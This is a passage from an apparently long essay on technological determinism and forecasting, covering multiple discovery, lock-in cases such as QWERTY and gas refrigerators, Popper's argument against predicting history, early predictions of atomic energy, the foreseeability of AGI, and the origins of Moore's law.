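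*Scientific Creativity* (Simonton, 2021) offers a theory of why one person's chance might be so small. It describes discovery as combining ideas and defines the creativity of a combination as *c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*), where *p* is the chance that the scientist thinks of the combination at once, *u* is how useful it is, and *v* is how much the scientist already knew about its usefulness. A combination with *p* = 0.2, *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.32. The score is highest for useful ideas that are unlikely to occur to the scientist and whose usefulness they didn't already know. On this theory, scientists have to try many combinations that fail, so even a very able scientist can easily miss a discovery they could have made.

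Price's 37% is still an extrapolation, because nobody can count missed discoveries. The average estimated from Merton's figures also depends on which figures are used. In a Poisson distribution, the number of triplets divided by the number of doublets equals a third of the average, which puts the average here at 0.85. The same reasoning with quadruplets and triplets gives an average of 1.33. The share of missed discoveries would be 43% with the lower average and 26% with the higher one.

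The table also shows more discoveries with five or more discoverers than the Poisson model predicts. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found a similar long tail in four datasets, including Merton's 264 cases and 1,434 collected by Simonton. They rejected the Poisson model but still defended Merton's view that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. They thought funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs come.

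We would expect a long tail if some problems attract far more people than others. Suppose 100 prominent problems have an average of five successful solvers each and 900 obscure ones have an average of 0.1. About 99 of the prominent problems will be solved, but about 814 of the obscure ones will not. In that case, the evidence for inevitability is strong for prominent problems and weak for obscure ones, much as Clancy concluded.

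Li and colleagues cannot determine how many breakthroughs never happened, because their new dataset includes only papers that were written. It consists of influential papers that largely replaced the older paper they cited most, grouped by that older paper. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing count as a pair, for example, because each reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of mathematical proof. But two papers with the same starting point do not necessarily contain the same discovery.

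### Civilisations without contact

The Americas offer a better test of independent invention, because their peoples had little or no contact with the Old World for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues note that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, monumental buildings, currency, tax officials and a hereditary nobility. Farming alone is strong evidence, since Kelly reports a consensus that people invented it about six times.

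Some items on the Aztec list need qualifying. The Maya, not the Aztecs, are the clear American case of a developed zero, and Spain's zero came from India by way of the Arab world. The Aztecs had elite warriors, but most of their soldiers were commoners called up for a campaign.

People in the two hemispheres invented many of the same things, but at very different times and without some of the steps that a single path would require. The Aztecs had no iron tools or wheeled vehicles. Craftsmen in Mexico had put wheels on small clay figures, but nobody there had built a cart, probably because there were no suitable animals to pull one. In the Andes, the Inca ran the largest state in the Americas without writing and kept records on knotted cords. Writing appeared in Mexico more than two thousand years after it did in Mesopotamia.

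Kelly tried to measure how similar the order of invention was across regions. He used 53 prehistoric innovations that the archaeologist John Troeng had traced to three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia. People in the Americas had also made 22 of them. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the sequences had a correlation of 0.93 across the three regions and 0.85 when he added the Americas. He concluded that technology develops in the same direction every time.

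The high correlations do not justify that conclusion. Troeng's list contains only innovations that appeared in at least three regions, so it excludes anything that one region invented and the others did not. Some of these innovations are so old that migrants could have carried them out of Africa. Any list that runs from stone flakes to farming will produce a high correlation if the earliest and latest items are in the right places, even if many in the middle are out of order.

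People around the Great Lakes of North America hammered tools out of natural copper thousands of years before anyone there made pots, which contradicts Kelly's further claim that metalworking always comes after pottery. His rule works better for smelting, which needs the kind of heat control that potters develop. But narrowing the rule to smelting after finding a counterexample makes it harder to refute.

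Isolation can also send people in different directions. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, its inhabitants eventually stopped making bone tools, for reasons that archaeologists still dispute. Scientific research diverges much faster. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the titles of papers from the two sides grew steadily less alike. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up fields that Americans had barely explored. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years before a Soviet colleague helped him with methods he hadn't known.

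### The technology tree as history

Another way to look for a single path is to build a technology tree. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a project to map the whole history of technology this way. Its creator has placed more than 1,550 technologies on a timeline, from stone tools to robotaxis, and drawn more than 1,700 connections between them. Every connection points from an earlier technology to a later one, so the tree is a directed acyclic graph, in which no chain can loop back to its start.

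Many of the connections are surprising, such as the one between the revolver and the film camera. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the Colt revolver's revolving mechanism for a camera that could take pictures of Venus in quick succession. His device inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which probably inspired Thomas Edison's film camera. Film cameras need some way to take pictures in quick succession, but inventors could surely have found one without revolvers. A tree that includes inspirations as well as requirements therefore records both how people happened to reach an invention and what they needed first.

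The map also shows some long delays. Craftsmen were blowing glass about 2,000 years ago, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Barnett and colleagues say technologies routinely appear soon after they become possible. The hourglass is a counterexample unless it also required something else, such as enough people who wanted one.

A historical technology tree alone cannot show that other trees were impossible, because it contains only what people built. This tree's creator also had to decide what counts as a separate technology, and he usually included only the first version of each. He compares the tree to political history, which helps people understand events better but doesn't let them predict what will happen next.

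### Bicycles, refrigerators and keyboards

Constructivists have studied moments when designers had a choice. In 1984 the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the bicycle their main example. The penny-farthing of the 1870s had its pedals fixed directly to the front wheel, so a larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. Athletic young men liked its speed and did not mind the risk. Women in long skirts and older men saw a dangerous machine that they could hardly mount. Pinch and Bijker argued that these groups judged the bicycle by different standards, so no purely technical test could have picked the best design.

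The air-filled tyre shows how such a disagreement can end. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Many cyclists thought it looked ridiculous, and racers had little interest in comfort. Then riders using it began to win races, and racers came to value it for its speed. By the end of the 1890s most manufacturers had settled on the "safety" bicycle, with two similar wheels and a chain driving the back one.

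A determinist can reply that the safety bicycle replaced the penny-farthing because it was better, and the evidence for this is strong. A chain let a small wheel turn several times for each turn of the pedals, so riders no longer had to sit high up to go fast. The argument works less well for later designs. In 1933 Francis Faure broke the record for distance cycled in an hour on a recumbent bicycle, on which the rider leans back with the pedals in front. The sport's governing body excluded recumbents from its races the next year, and the upright design kept its place in the sport that did most to publicise new bicycles.

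Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of technology, made a similar case about refrigerators in *More Work for Mother* (1983). An electric refrigerator uses a motor to compress a fluid. A gas refrigerator uses a small flame to drive ammonia through a cycle of evaporation and absorption, so it needs no motor and makes almost no noise. Both were on sale in the United States by the late 1920s. General Electric, which also sold equipment to power companies, spent heavily on developing and advertising the electric kind. Servel, the main maker of gas refrigerators, was much smaller. Cowan concluded that the electric design won mainly because bigger companies backed it.

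Gas refrigerators needed more energy for the same cooling because they used the absorption cycle, but they were not necessarily more expensive to run where gas was cheap. Cowan's case shows that a workable alternative lost to better-funded rivals, though nobody can show that it would have won with equal funding. American households would probably have got mechanical refrigerators either way.

In a more disputed example, the economist Paul David argued in 1985 that the QWERTY keyboard was an inferior standard that had survived by historical accident. On his account, the layout reduced jamming in early typewriters. Typists then learned it because most machines used it, and firms bought those machines because most typists knew it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, and a US Navy study during the Second World War reported that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

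Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious flaws in the Navy study and evidence that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had been involved in the research. A government study in 1956 found that typists who switched to his layout needed weeks of training to recover their old speed, and that typists given further training on QWERTY then improved more than those who had switched. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that QWERTY had beaten many competitors in the early typewriter market.

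"The Fable of the Keys" greatly weakens the claim that the world is stuck with a bad keyboard, but it does much less to show that QWERTY had to win. French and German typists use slightly different layouts without obvious harm. If several layouts were about equally good, something other than efficiency must have determined which one became standard.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how accidents could decide such contests. He assumed increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. In his basic model, buyers arrive in random order, some preferring technology A and others B. If A happens to get far enough ahead, even buyers who would otherwise prefer B choose A, and B never recovers.

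An urn model shows the same result. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, which stand for two technologies of equal merit. At each step, someone draws three balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, then adds a ball of whichever colour came up more often.

The first addition is equally likely to be red or blue. Suppose it is red, so the urn holds two red balls and one blue. The chance that the next addition is red is then 74%. If it is, the chance rises to 84%, and after another red it is 90%. Blue can still catch up if it gets lucky early on, but this becomes less likely as red's lead grows. If the process continues for ever, the share of one colour approaches 100% with probability 1. Since the colours start equal, each has a 50% chance of winning. Someone who knows the rules exactly can therefore predict that one colour will take over but cannot predict which.

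The result depends on how strongly early success attracts new adopters. If people draw only one ball each time and add another of the same colour, the shares still become stable, but the final split can be anything, such as 60% red and 40% blue. A small early advantage leads to complete dominance only when the leader attracts more than its current share of new adopters.

A better technology can also lose in Arthur's model. Suppose A is worth more to the first few buyers but B would improve faster if people used it. Buyers who consider only their own immediate benefit will keep choosing A, so B never improves.

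Liebowitz and Margolis replied that someone who owns B has a reason to prevent this, perhaps by selling it cheaply at first and making the money back later. That works only if the owner can raise the money and knows that B is better. Arthur proved that lock-in can happen under stated conditions, but historians still have to find out how often real markets meet them. His model also starts with two technologies that do the same job, so it can't show whether anyone would have invented a technology for that job in the first place.

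### Broad functions and particular designs

Allan Dafoe suggests that determinists and constructivists may each be right at a different scale, and these cases fit that idea well. Many people found ways to make electric light, keep food cold or travel on two wheels, but their designs varied. Kelly likewise calls the electric light bulb inevitable, but not a specific shape and filament. One history he cites lists 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison. Clancy similarly compares knowledge to a tree with a sturdy trunk and less certain branches and twigs.

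Wartime physics is an unusually good example. Kelly describes Spencer Weart's research on teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States that worked on nuclear energy in secret. Six of the teams separately derived the four-factor formula, which helps engineers calculate when a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. But they wrote it differently and emphasised different parts, and four largely ignored it. The teams were not completely independent, since physicists everywhere had read about the discovery of nuclear fission before the secrecy began.

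The reconciliation may be impossible to refute if it claims only that broad functions converge while details vary. Almost any two technologies look alike under a broad enough description and differ under a narrow enough one, so a defender can always call a similarity a function and a difference a detail.

Whether invention seems to follow one path or many depends on how broadly each invention is described, as record-keeping shows. Every large state has had some way to keep records, including the Inca, who used knotted cords. People invented writing independently only three or four times. Nearly all the world's alphabets descend from a single early Semitic script, so the alphabet looks more like a lucky invention that other people copied. It is true that large states develop record-keeping, but this is almost empty, since it is hard to see how anyone could tax millions of people without records.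 Theng narrower claim that large states develop writing is more informative, but the Inca are a counterexample to it as a universal rule.

The reconciliation can be tested if people decide how to describe a technology before they look at the evidence, count the societies that lack it as well as those that have it, and state how much time, population and outside contact they are allowing for. On this test, Dafoe's idea holds up well as a statement of tendencies, but it has important exceptions, even for technologies as broad as wheeled transport.

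Besides breadth, the number of workable designs also matters. Hall and Héroult's process is very specific, yet both men found it in the same year and industry still uses it. Keyboard layouts vary because many of them work. A better version of Dafoe's idea is therefore that technologies converge when few good solutions are physically possible and many people are looking for one. Engineers could sometimes count the workable alternatives in advance, which would make the claim easier to refute.

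Differences in design can also have large social effects. Some matter little, such as whether a refrigerator hums, but a choice that looks like a detail to an engineer can decide which companies prosper or what a city looks like. So even if inventors converge on technologies with the same broad function, how people live may still depend on the design.

### Machine intelligence and large language models

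How inevitable artificial intelligence looks also depends on how broadly one describes it. Machine intelligence in general is a broad function, and several parts of its history involve multiple discovery. Konrad Zuse had a working programmable computer in Germany by 1941, independently of British and American work. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each connection in a neural network should change during training, also has several inventors. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying mathematics in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks a few years later, and other researchers rediscovered it in the 1980s.

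Large language models are a much narrower target. They are neural networks trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. Current models draw heavily on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. They also rely on chips first developed for video games and on the enormous amount of writing that people had put online for other reasons. With less text available, researchers might have put more effort into systems that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, an approach some had used to master board games. Such systems might have reached similar abilities much later, or in a different order.

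The similar language models that many companies built within a few years of one another are weak evidence of convergence, because those companies read the same papers, bought the same chips and hired one another's staff. Barnett and colleagues argue from timing instead. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, only two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. The delay was short, but OpenAI was already building larger versions of a known design as quickly as it could. The example is therefore much better evidence of how fast a well-funded company can use new computing power than of whether somebody had to invent that design.

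Most definitions of AGI describe what a system can do and leave open how it works, so AGI is closer to a broad category of invention than to a specific design. The record of invention supports the prediction that people will eventually build some form of AGI more strongly than the prediction that it will be a large language model. Even the broader prediction assumes that AGI is possible and that many people keep trying to build it.

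There is no second, isolated AI industry to check these predictions against. The Soviet Union came closest to having a separate computer industry, and its engineers tried unusual designs. The Setun, built in Moscow in 1958, used digits with three possible values instead of the usual two. But in the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's machines, and much of the country's computing followed the American path as a result.

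## If the course of technology is determined, can it be foreseen?

The record of invention suggests that when many people look for something useful, somebody usually finds it. Whether anyone can know this beforehand is a separate question. A person who foresees a technology might foresee any of five things:

- that people will gain the capability at all
- the method they will use
- the order in which it and related technologies will appear
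- the date
- the effect on society

The aeroplane shows how little foreseeing one aspect of a technology, such as its method, may reveal about others, such as its date or effects. In the 1890s there was good reason to expect flying machines, because birds fly and the German engineer Otto Lilienthal was already gliding. Inventors disagreed about the method, and some relied on steam engines. Lilienthal was right about the order of development, in that he thought people should master gliding before adding power. By 1901 Wilbur Wright knew as much about the method as almost anyone alive, yet he told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903. They also misjudged the effect of their invention. Orville later recalled that they had expected the aeroplane to make further wars practically impossible.

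Even if a technology is certain to come, its date can be uncertain. Suppose researchers have the same chance of inventing a machine every year until they succeed. If they keep trying forever, they will succeed with probability 1, however small that chance is. But they have an even chance of success within 69 years if the annual chance is 1%, and within seven years if it is 10%.

Knowing that events will happen in a fixed order is also not enough to predict when they will happen. Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik theorist, thought that social scientists could make predictions just as natural scientists do. But he added that Marxists did not claim to know the speed of social processes, so they could predict the direction of events but not their timing (Jordan, *Philosophy and Ideology*, 1963). Without a date, the prediction that capitalism will fall is very hard to refute, since a Marxist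 can always say it will happen later.

With the other items, too, someone can be confident about one question without knowing the answer to a related one. In W. Brian Arthur's model, someone can be sure that one of the competing technologies will take over without knowing which. A determinist about effects might be convinced that cheap cars always make cities spread out without knowing whether anyone will invent a cheap car.

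### Determinism without prediction, and prediction without determinism

A process can follow an exact rule and still be impossible to forecast. One such process starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). The starting number determines every later one. The table shows two runs whose starting numbers differ by 0.0001.

| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
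| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 |
| 1 | 0.6400 | 0.6402 |
| 3 | 0.2890 | 0.2899 |
| 5 | 0.5854 | 0.5815 |
| 7 | 0.1133 | 0.1034 |
| 9 | 0.9616 | 0.9332 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 |
| 11 | 0.5039 | 0.7484 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.7533 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 |

For the first seven steps, each run roughly matches the other. By the thirteenth, one number is almost zero and the other is about three-quarters. Small gaps between runs double at each step on average, which is behaviour mathematicians call chaos. Measuring the starting number a million times more precisely would therefore extend the forecast by only about twenty steps.

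Radioactive decay can be forecast even though, on the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing in an atom's past determines when it will decay. Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days. If a sample contains a million of its atoms, about 500,000 will remain after eight days, and the true number will almost always be within 1,500 of that. The forecast works because the sample is large. With only four atoms, the chance that exactly two remain after eight days is three in eight.

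According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all" for people and other finite agents. The same holds for the study of society. Roberts points out in *There are no Laws of the Social Sciences* that a lack of social laws would not prove that human affairs are undetermined. The laws of physics might fix every human event in terms that no historian could use.

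Technological determinists usually claim that many people's separate efforts add up to a steady result whoever succeeds first, much as in the half-life example. They rarely claim that physics fixes each invention. Similarly, a marble dropped into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever it lands. Small differences in its starting point shrink instead of growing as they do in the chaotic calculation, so a forecaster does not need to know that point exactly.

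Even if the course of technology is determined, a forecaster still has to know what determines it. If technology followed a fixed sequence that nobody had worked out, people would learn each step only when they reached it.

### Heilbroner's inference and Dafoe's reply

Robert Heilbroner used predictability as evidence for determinism, along with simultaneous invention and the absence of sudden leaps. He argued that technical progress had "always seemed intrinsically predictable". He allowed for surprises and did not think anyone could draw up a timetable of discoveries, but he thought many scientists would be willing to make general predictions about technical capabilities twenty-five or even fifty years ahead. This suggested to him that technology develops in sequence.

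People's willingness to predict technology is weak evidence that it can be foreseen, because confident people are often wrong. Heilbroner cited a published catalogue of such "chastening mistakes". He added that modern forecasters tended to project likely lines of scientific advance, or what future technology would do, rather than whether a specific machine would work. In this report's terms, they had retreated from predicting methods to predicting capabilities.

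Even a good record of prediction would not show that technology has its own direction. In 1961 President John F. Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Someone who trusted the programme could have predicted the 1969 landing quite well, but only because a government had decided to pay for it. Forecasts would be better evidence for Heilbroner's view if the forecasters had no influence over the outcome, wrote their predictions down in advance, and got the order of developments right in fields where nobody was following a plan.

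Heilbroner was more guarded about effects. He thought someone who knew the technology of the next fifty years could describe the skills and supervision it would need, but not the politics of the society using it. A society built on computers would have technicians and bureaucrats, but he could not say whether it would have capitalists or commissars.

Bruce Bimber had excluded unintended consequences from determinism, but Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that if technologies had powerful effects that nobody foresaw, this would be hard determinism, because people can hardly choose an effect they do not know about.

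Together, the two arguments could make determinism impossible to refute, because successful forecasts and complete surprises would both count in its favour. They are consistent only because Heilbroner was arguing about the direction of technology and Dafoe about its effects.

Dafoe's point also depends on how long the ignorance lasts. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants around 1930, and nobody suspected that they would damage the ozone layer. Two chemists warned of the danger in 1974, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. The damage was serious, but people could act once they understood it. An unforeseen effect leaves people no choice only if it becomes irreversible before anyone notices it, or if nobody can give up the technology without too great a loss.

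### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, thought he could show that nobody can predict history at all. His target was historicism, his name for the belief that laws of history allow people to predict its future course. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, takes the definitive version from Popper's 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. It has five steps:

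1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore, the basic aim of historicism is misguided, and historicism collapses.

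McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and controlling births. McDonough thinks Karl Marx's predictions failed for a similar reason, and adds that capitalists could read Marx and change their behavior.

The third step is too strong, because the first two show only that nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. Some predictions hold whatever anyone discovers. For example, twenty years from now the world cannot contain more people over sixty than it now contains over forty. Popper accepted a limit of this kind, writing in the same preface that economists, for example, could still predict that certain developments would occur under certain conditions.

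Most of the dispute concerns the second step. Popper found it convincing in itself, since people cannot know today what they will first learn tomorrow. He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had one, which he later published in *The Open Universe* (1982). His summary of the proof, quoted in naimisha_forest's blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, is that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

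The example of a computer roughly shows why a predictor cannot work out its own future knowledge. Suppose the computer must print at noon the result of a calculation that will finish at one o'clock. It can do this only if there is a shortcut, but then it reaches the result at noon, so the result is no longer in the future. Popper applied the conclusion to whole societies, because predictors who share their work form one larger predictor with the same limit.

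The computer could still print at noon that it will determine by one o'clock whether a certain number is prime. It would be predicting which question it will answer and when, but not the answer. Popper's proof therefore does not rule out every useful forecast of future knowledge.

#### MacIntyre's wheel

In 1981 the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made the same point with an example he credited to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the future.

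MacIntyre limited the argument to radically new concepts. He did not count the flying machine as one, because anybody who knew about birds and machines could combine the two ideas. He also distinguished a rational prediction from a lucky one. Jules Verne may have described submarines and aircraft in his novels, but MacIntyre did not think this showed that Verne had grounds for expecting them.

The example works because the wheel is so simple that describing it nearly amounts to inventing it. This is true of few modern technologies. People can describe what a cure for Alzheimer's disease would do without getting any closer to making one. Likewise, someone in the Stone Age could have predicted an easier way to move heavy loads without needing the word "wheel".

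MacIntyre also argued that the future of mathematics is unpredictable as a matter of logic. He relied on Alonzo Church's 1936 proof that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre inferred that no program could identify even some of the unproved statements that mathematicians would prove within ten years.

This does not follow, because Church's theorem rules out a procedure that is right about every statement, and a forecaster can be useful by being right more often than chance. Mathematicians can also write only proofs of limited length in ten years. A computer could in principle check every possible proof below a given length and then stop, though the search would take far too long in practice.

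### Foreseeing an answer without having it

MacIntyre thought that nobody could have rationally predicted the theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936, or the later work on computers that relied on it. But David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had posed the question that the theorem answered in a 1928 textbook, and Church answered it independently of Turing. A mathematician in 1930 could reasonably have expected somebody to settle the question before long, but would not have had Turing's method, which involved imagining a simple general-purpose computer. Hilbert had also hoped for the opposite answer.

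Television is a similar case. *Popper and the Course of History*, an article in Mises Wire, mentions people who predicted it at the beginning of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. Some of them also foresaw how it might work. In 1908 the Scottish engineer Alan Archibald Campbell Swinton suggested using cathode-ray tubes to both capture and display the picture, about two decades before anyone made electronic television work.

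The Mises Wire article makes a different objection to Popper, who defined future knowledge as knowledge that people do not yet have. It follows trivially that nobody has such knowledge now, but not that anyone will ever gain it. The article compares this with a professor who tells students they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any questions the students can't answer.

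This is a fair criticism of Popper's claim to have proved his point by logic alone. It has little practical importance, because the history of science gives overwhelming evidence that people will learn unexpected things. The article concedes this. The better reply to Popper is that knowledge comes in parts, and people can often foresee what a discovery will let them do before they know what the discovery is.

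#### Trends and laws

Popper also objected that historicists confused trends with laws. A law holds everywhere, while a trend depends on particular conditions and can reverse when they change. Astronomers can predict eclipses years ahead because they combine laws with knowledge of the solar system, which is well isolated and repeats its movements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought such long-range predictions were possible only for systems like this, and that modern society was clearly not one.

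A forecast can be useful without guaranteeing anything, so it can rest on a trend even though Popper was right that trends guarantee nothing. Life insurers set prices using past death rates, though no law of nature fixes how many fifty-year-olds will die next year. A war or an epidemic can make their estimates wrong, but the estimates are still much better than guesses. Popper would have resisted this reply because he denied that past cases can support conclusions about future ones, a position few forecasters could accept.

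How well a trend supports a forecast depends partly on how far ahead the forecaster looks. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate for someone who knows only the trend's record. If the trend has held for *n* years in a row, the chance that it will hold for the next *m* years is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After twenty unbroken years, the chance that it holds for one more is 21/22, or about 95%, but the chance falls to 21/41, or about 51%, for another twenty. Knowing why the trend exists can raise or lower these figures substantially, so a forecaster should state the conditions the trend depends on.

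### Atomic energy before 1939

Physicists and chemists had predicted atomic energy for almost forty years, but the discovery that made it possible still shocked them. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces their predictions from the early days of radioactivity. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might need only a suitable detonator. Fellow chemist William Ramsay said in 1911 that a way to speed up the decay of ordinary elements would alter the whole future of the human race. In 1922 Francis Aston calculated that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back.

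They foresaw the capability and some of its effects, but not the method. Soddy had explained what was missing. Each reaction in a chemical explosive sets off others, but the decay of one radioactive atom did not make the next one decay.

In 1932 two members of Ernest Rutherford's laboratory split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and newspapers predicted an age of limitless energy. But so few protons hit their targets that the experiment used far more energy than it released. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine".

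The qualification makes Rutherford's remark a conditional forecast, but some accounts soon dropped it. Two days later, *Marsh of Science* (1933), in New Zealand's Evening Star, reported only that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. This blunter version may be partly fair, since another account of the speech has him adding that physicists would probably never control atomic energy on a commercial scale. Although he was right about firing protons at lithium, he was wrong about the longer term.

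Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in London. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his response to 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke. While crossing a street, Szilard thought that an element might split when it absorbed one neutron and release two. Those two could split two more atoms, releasing four neutrons, and so on. The neutrons would provide the link between one atom and the next that Soddy had found missing. After eighty doublings, one neutron would become about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

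By MacIntyre's standard the idea was hardly radical. Chemists already knew about chain reactions, and James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. Rutherford could have combined the two, but he did not. A concept can therefore be hard to foresee even when it is easy to build from existing ones.

Szilard knew in outline how to produce a nuclear chain reaction but not which element would work. He suspected beryllium, partly because physicists had published an incorrect mass for helium. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He tried to raise £2,000 to test all 92 known elements, but other physicists showed little interest.

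Enrico Fermi's team in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons that year. They were splitting its atoms but thought they had made new, heavier elements. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split in two, and Frisch named the process fission. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had shown that fission released the extra neutrons Szilard needed.

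Even then, physicists disagreed about what would follow. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, tells how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about a chain reaction. Fermi answered "Nuts!" and explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Badash and colleagues found that nuclear physicists in 1939 generally thought the next generation would have to build a weapon because it was so distant. Fermi's reactor achieved a chain reaction on 2 December 1942, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945.

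This story, often cited by people who expect sudden advances, is a single case, and it is famous because the sceptics were wrong. In 1903 newspapers reported that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world, but no such car ever appeared. Aston was right about the energy in hydrogen, but a century later power stations still do not run on it. An expert's dismissal is not evidence that a breakthrough is close. Rutherford's mistake shows only that when one idea is missing, even the best-informed person may be unable to tell whether it is a day or a century away.

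### What can people foresee about AGI?

Popper's argument does not rule out predicting that people will build AGI. Definitions of AGI mostly describe abilities that people already have, so a forecaster can say what it would do without inventing a radically new concept. Human brains also show that physical systems can have those abilities, much as birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible. These points make the prediction reasonable to consider, but it still needs evidence that researchers can solve the remaining problems and will keep working on them.

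The method for reaching AGI is harder to foresee. Popper's argument applies if AGI requires a concept that nobody has thought of, because nobody can describe that concept now. It hardly applies if researchers can reach AGI by enlarging and improving systems they already understand. Researchers disagree about which is true, and logic cannot settle the question because the answer depends on how AI systems work.

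People can identify some of the order in which technologies must develop, since transformative AI has prerequisites such as enough computing power. But their list of prerequisites may be incomplete. Physicists in 1933 could not have listed fission, for example, because it was not discovered until 1938.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are most useful when the remaining obstacles are familiar ones, such as the cost of chips or the time needed to build power stations, because engineers can estimate from experience how long these will take to overcome. If the obstacle is a missing idea, a forecaster can do little more than assign a probability to each year, based on how many people are looking for the idea and how quickly they have solved similar problems. In either case, an honest forecast gives a range of dates with probabilities, and believing that AGI is inevitable does not narrow that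 range.

Popper's argument applies most strongly to the effects of AGI. People would use AGI to make discoveries, so its later effects would depend on knowledge that nobody has yet. Vernor Vinge's idea of a technological "singularity", beyond which people cannot foresee events, rests partly on the same reasoning. Some early effects are easier to predict, if the forecaster states the conditions. If a machine does a job as well as a person and costs less, employers will have a reason to use it. Whether they do, and who gains, will also depend on laws, unions and voters, and AI researchers have no special ability to predict what lawmakers, unions and voters will decide.

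## Can long-run technological trends be extended to artificial general intelligence?

The computer chip is perhaps the best example of a technology that has followed a predictable course. In 1965 Gordon Moore, the research director at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the most economical number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, and engineers soon called the trend Moore's law. Large chips now hold tens of billions of transistors, the switches that do a chip's computing.

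Moore's original argument was about cost. Mollick (2006) explains that processing a silicon wafer costs about the same however many components it holds, so each component gets cheaper as engineers fit more of them on a chip. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, so the cost per component falls at first and then rises. Tuomi reports in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that Moore put the lowest cost per component at about 10 components per chip in 1962 and about 50 in 1965.

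### A law of technology or an industry plan?

In a 2005 article, "Moore's Law and Technological Determinism", the historian of computing Paul Ceruzzi treated Moore's law as evidence for determinism. Chip density had grown steadily through decades of political and economic change, which is hard to explain if social forces set the pace of technology. The IT History Society's *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor* describes the law as "unnerving" to historians of technology, because they usually hold that technical change depends on politics and circumstance.

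In a passage that Mollick quotes, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie complained that researchers took Moore's law for a "natural trajectory" and studied its effects but not its causes. He thought such a trend could persist because people expected it to. A chipmaker that believes its rivals will double the number of components on a chip in two years has to budget to do the same, and if every firm does so, the forecast comes true.

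The historian Cyrus Mody explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that the industry needed a shared target because different firms make the lenses, chemicals and etching tools for chips, and they have to start work years before anyone uses their products together. Moore's law gave them a common goal and schedule. From the 1990s the industry published these targets in technology roadmaps. According to Misa (2019), the roadmaps gave exact chip dimensions, which all the firms then tried to achieve.

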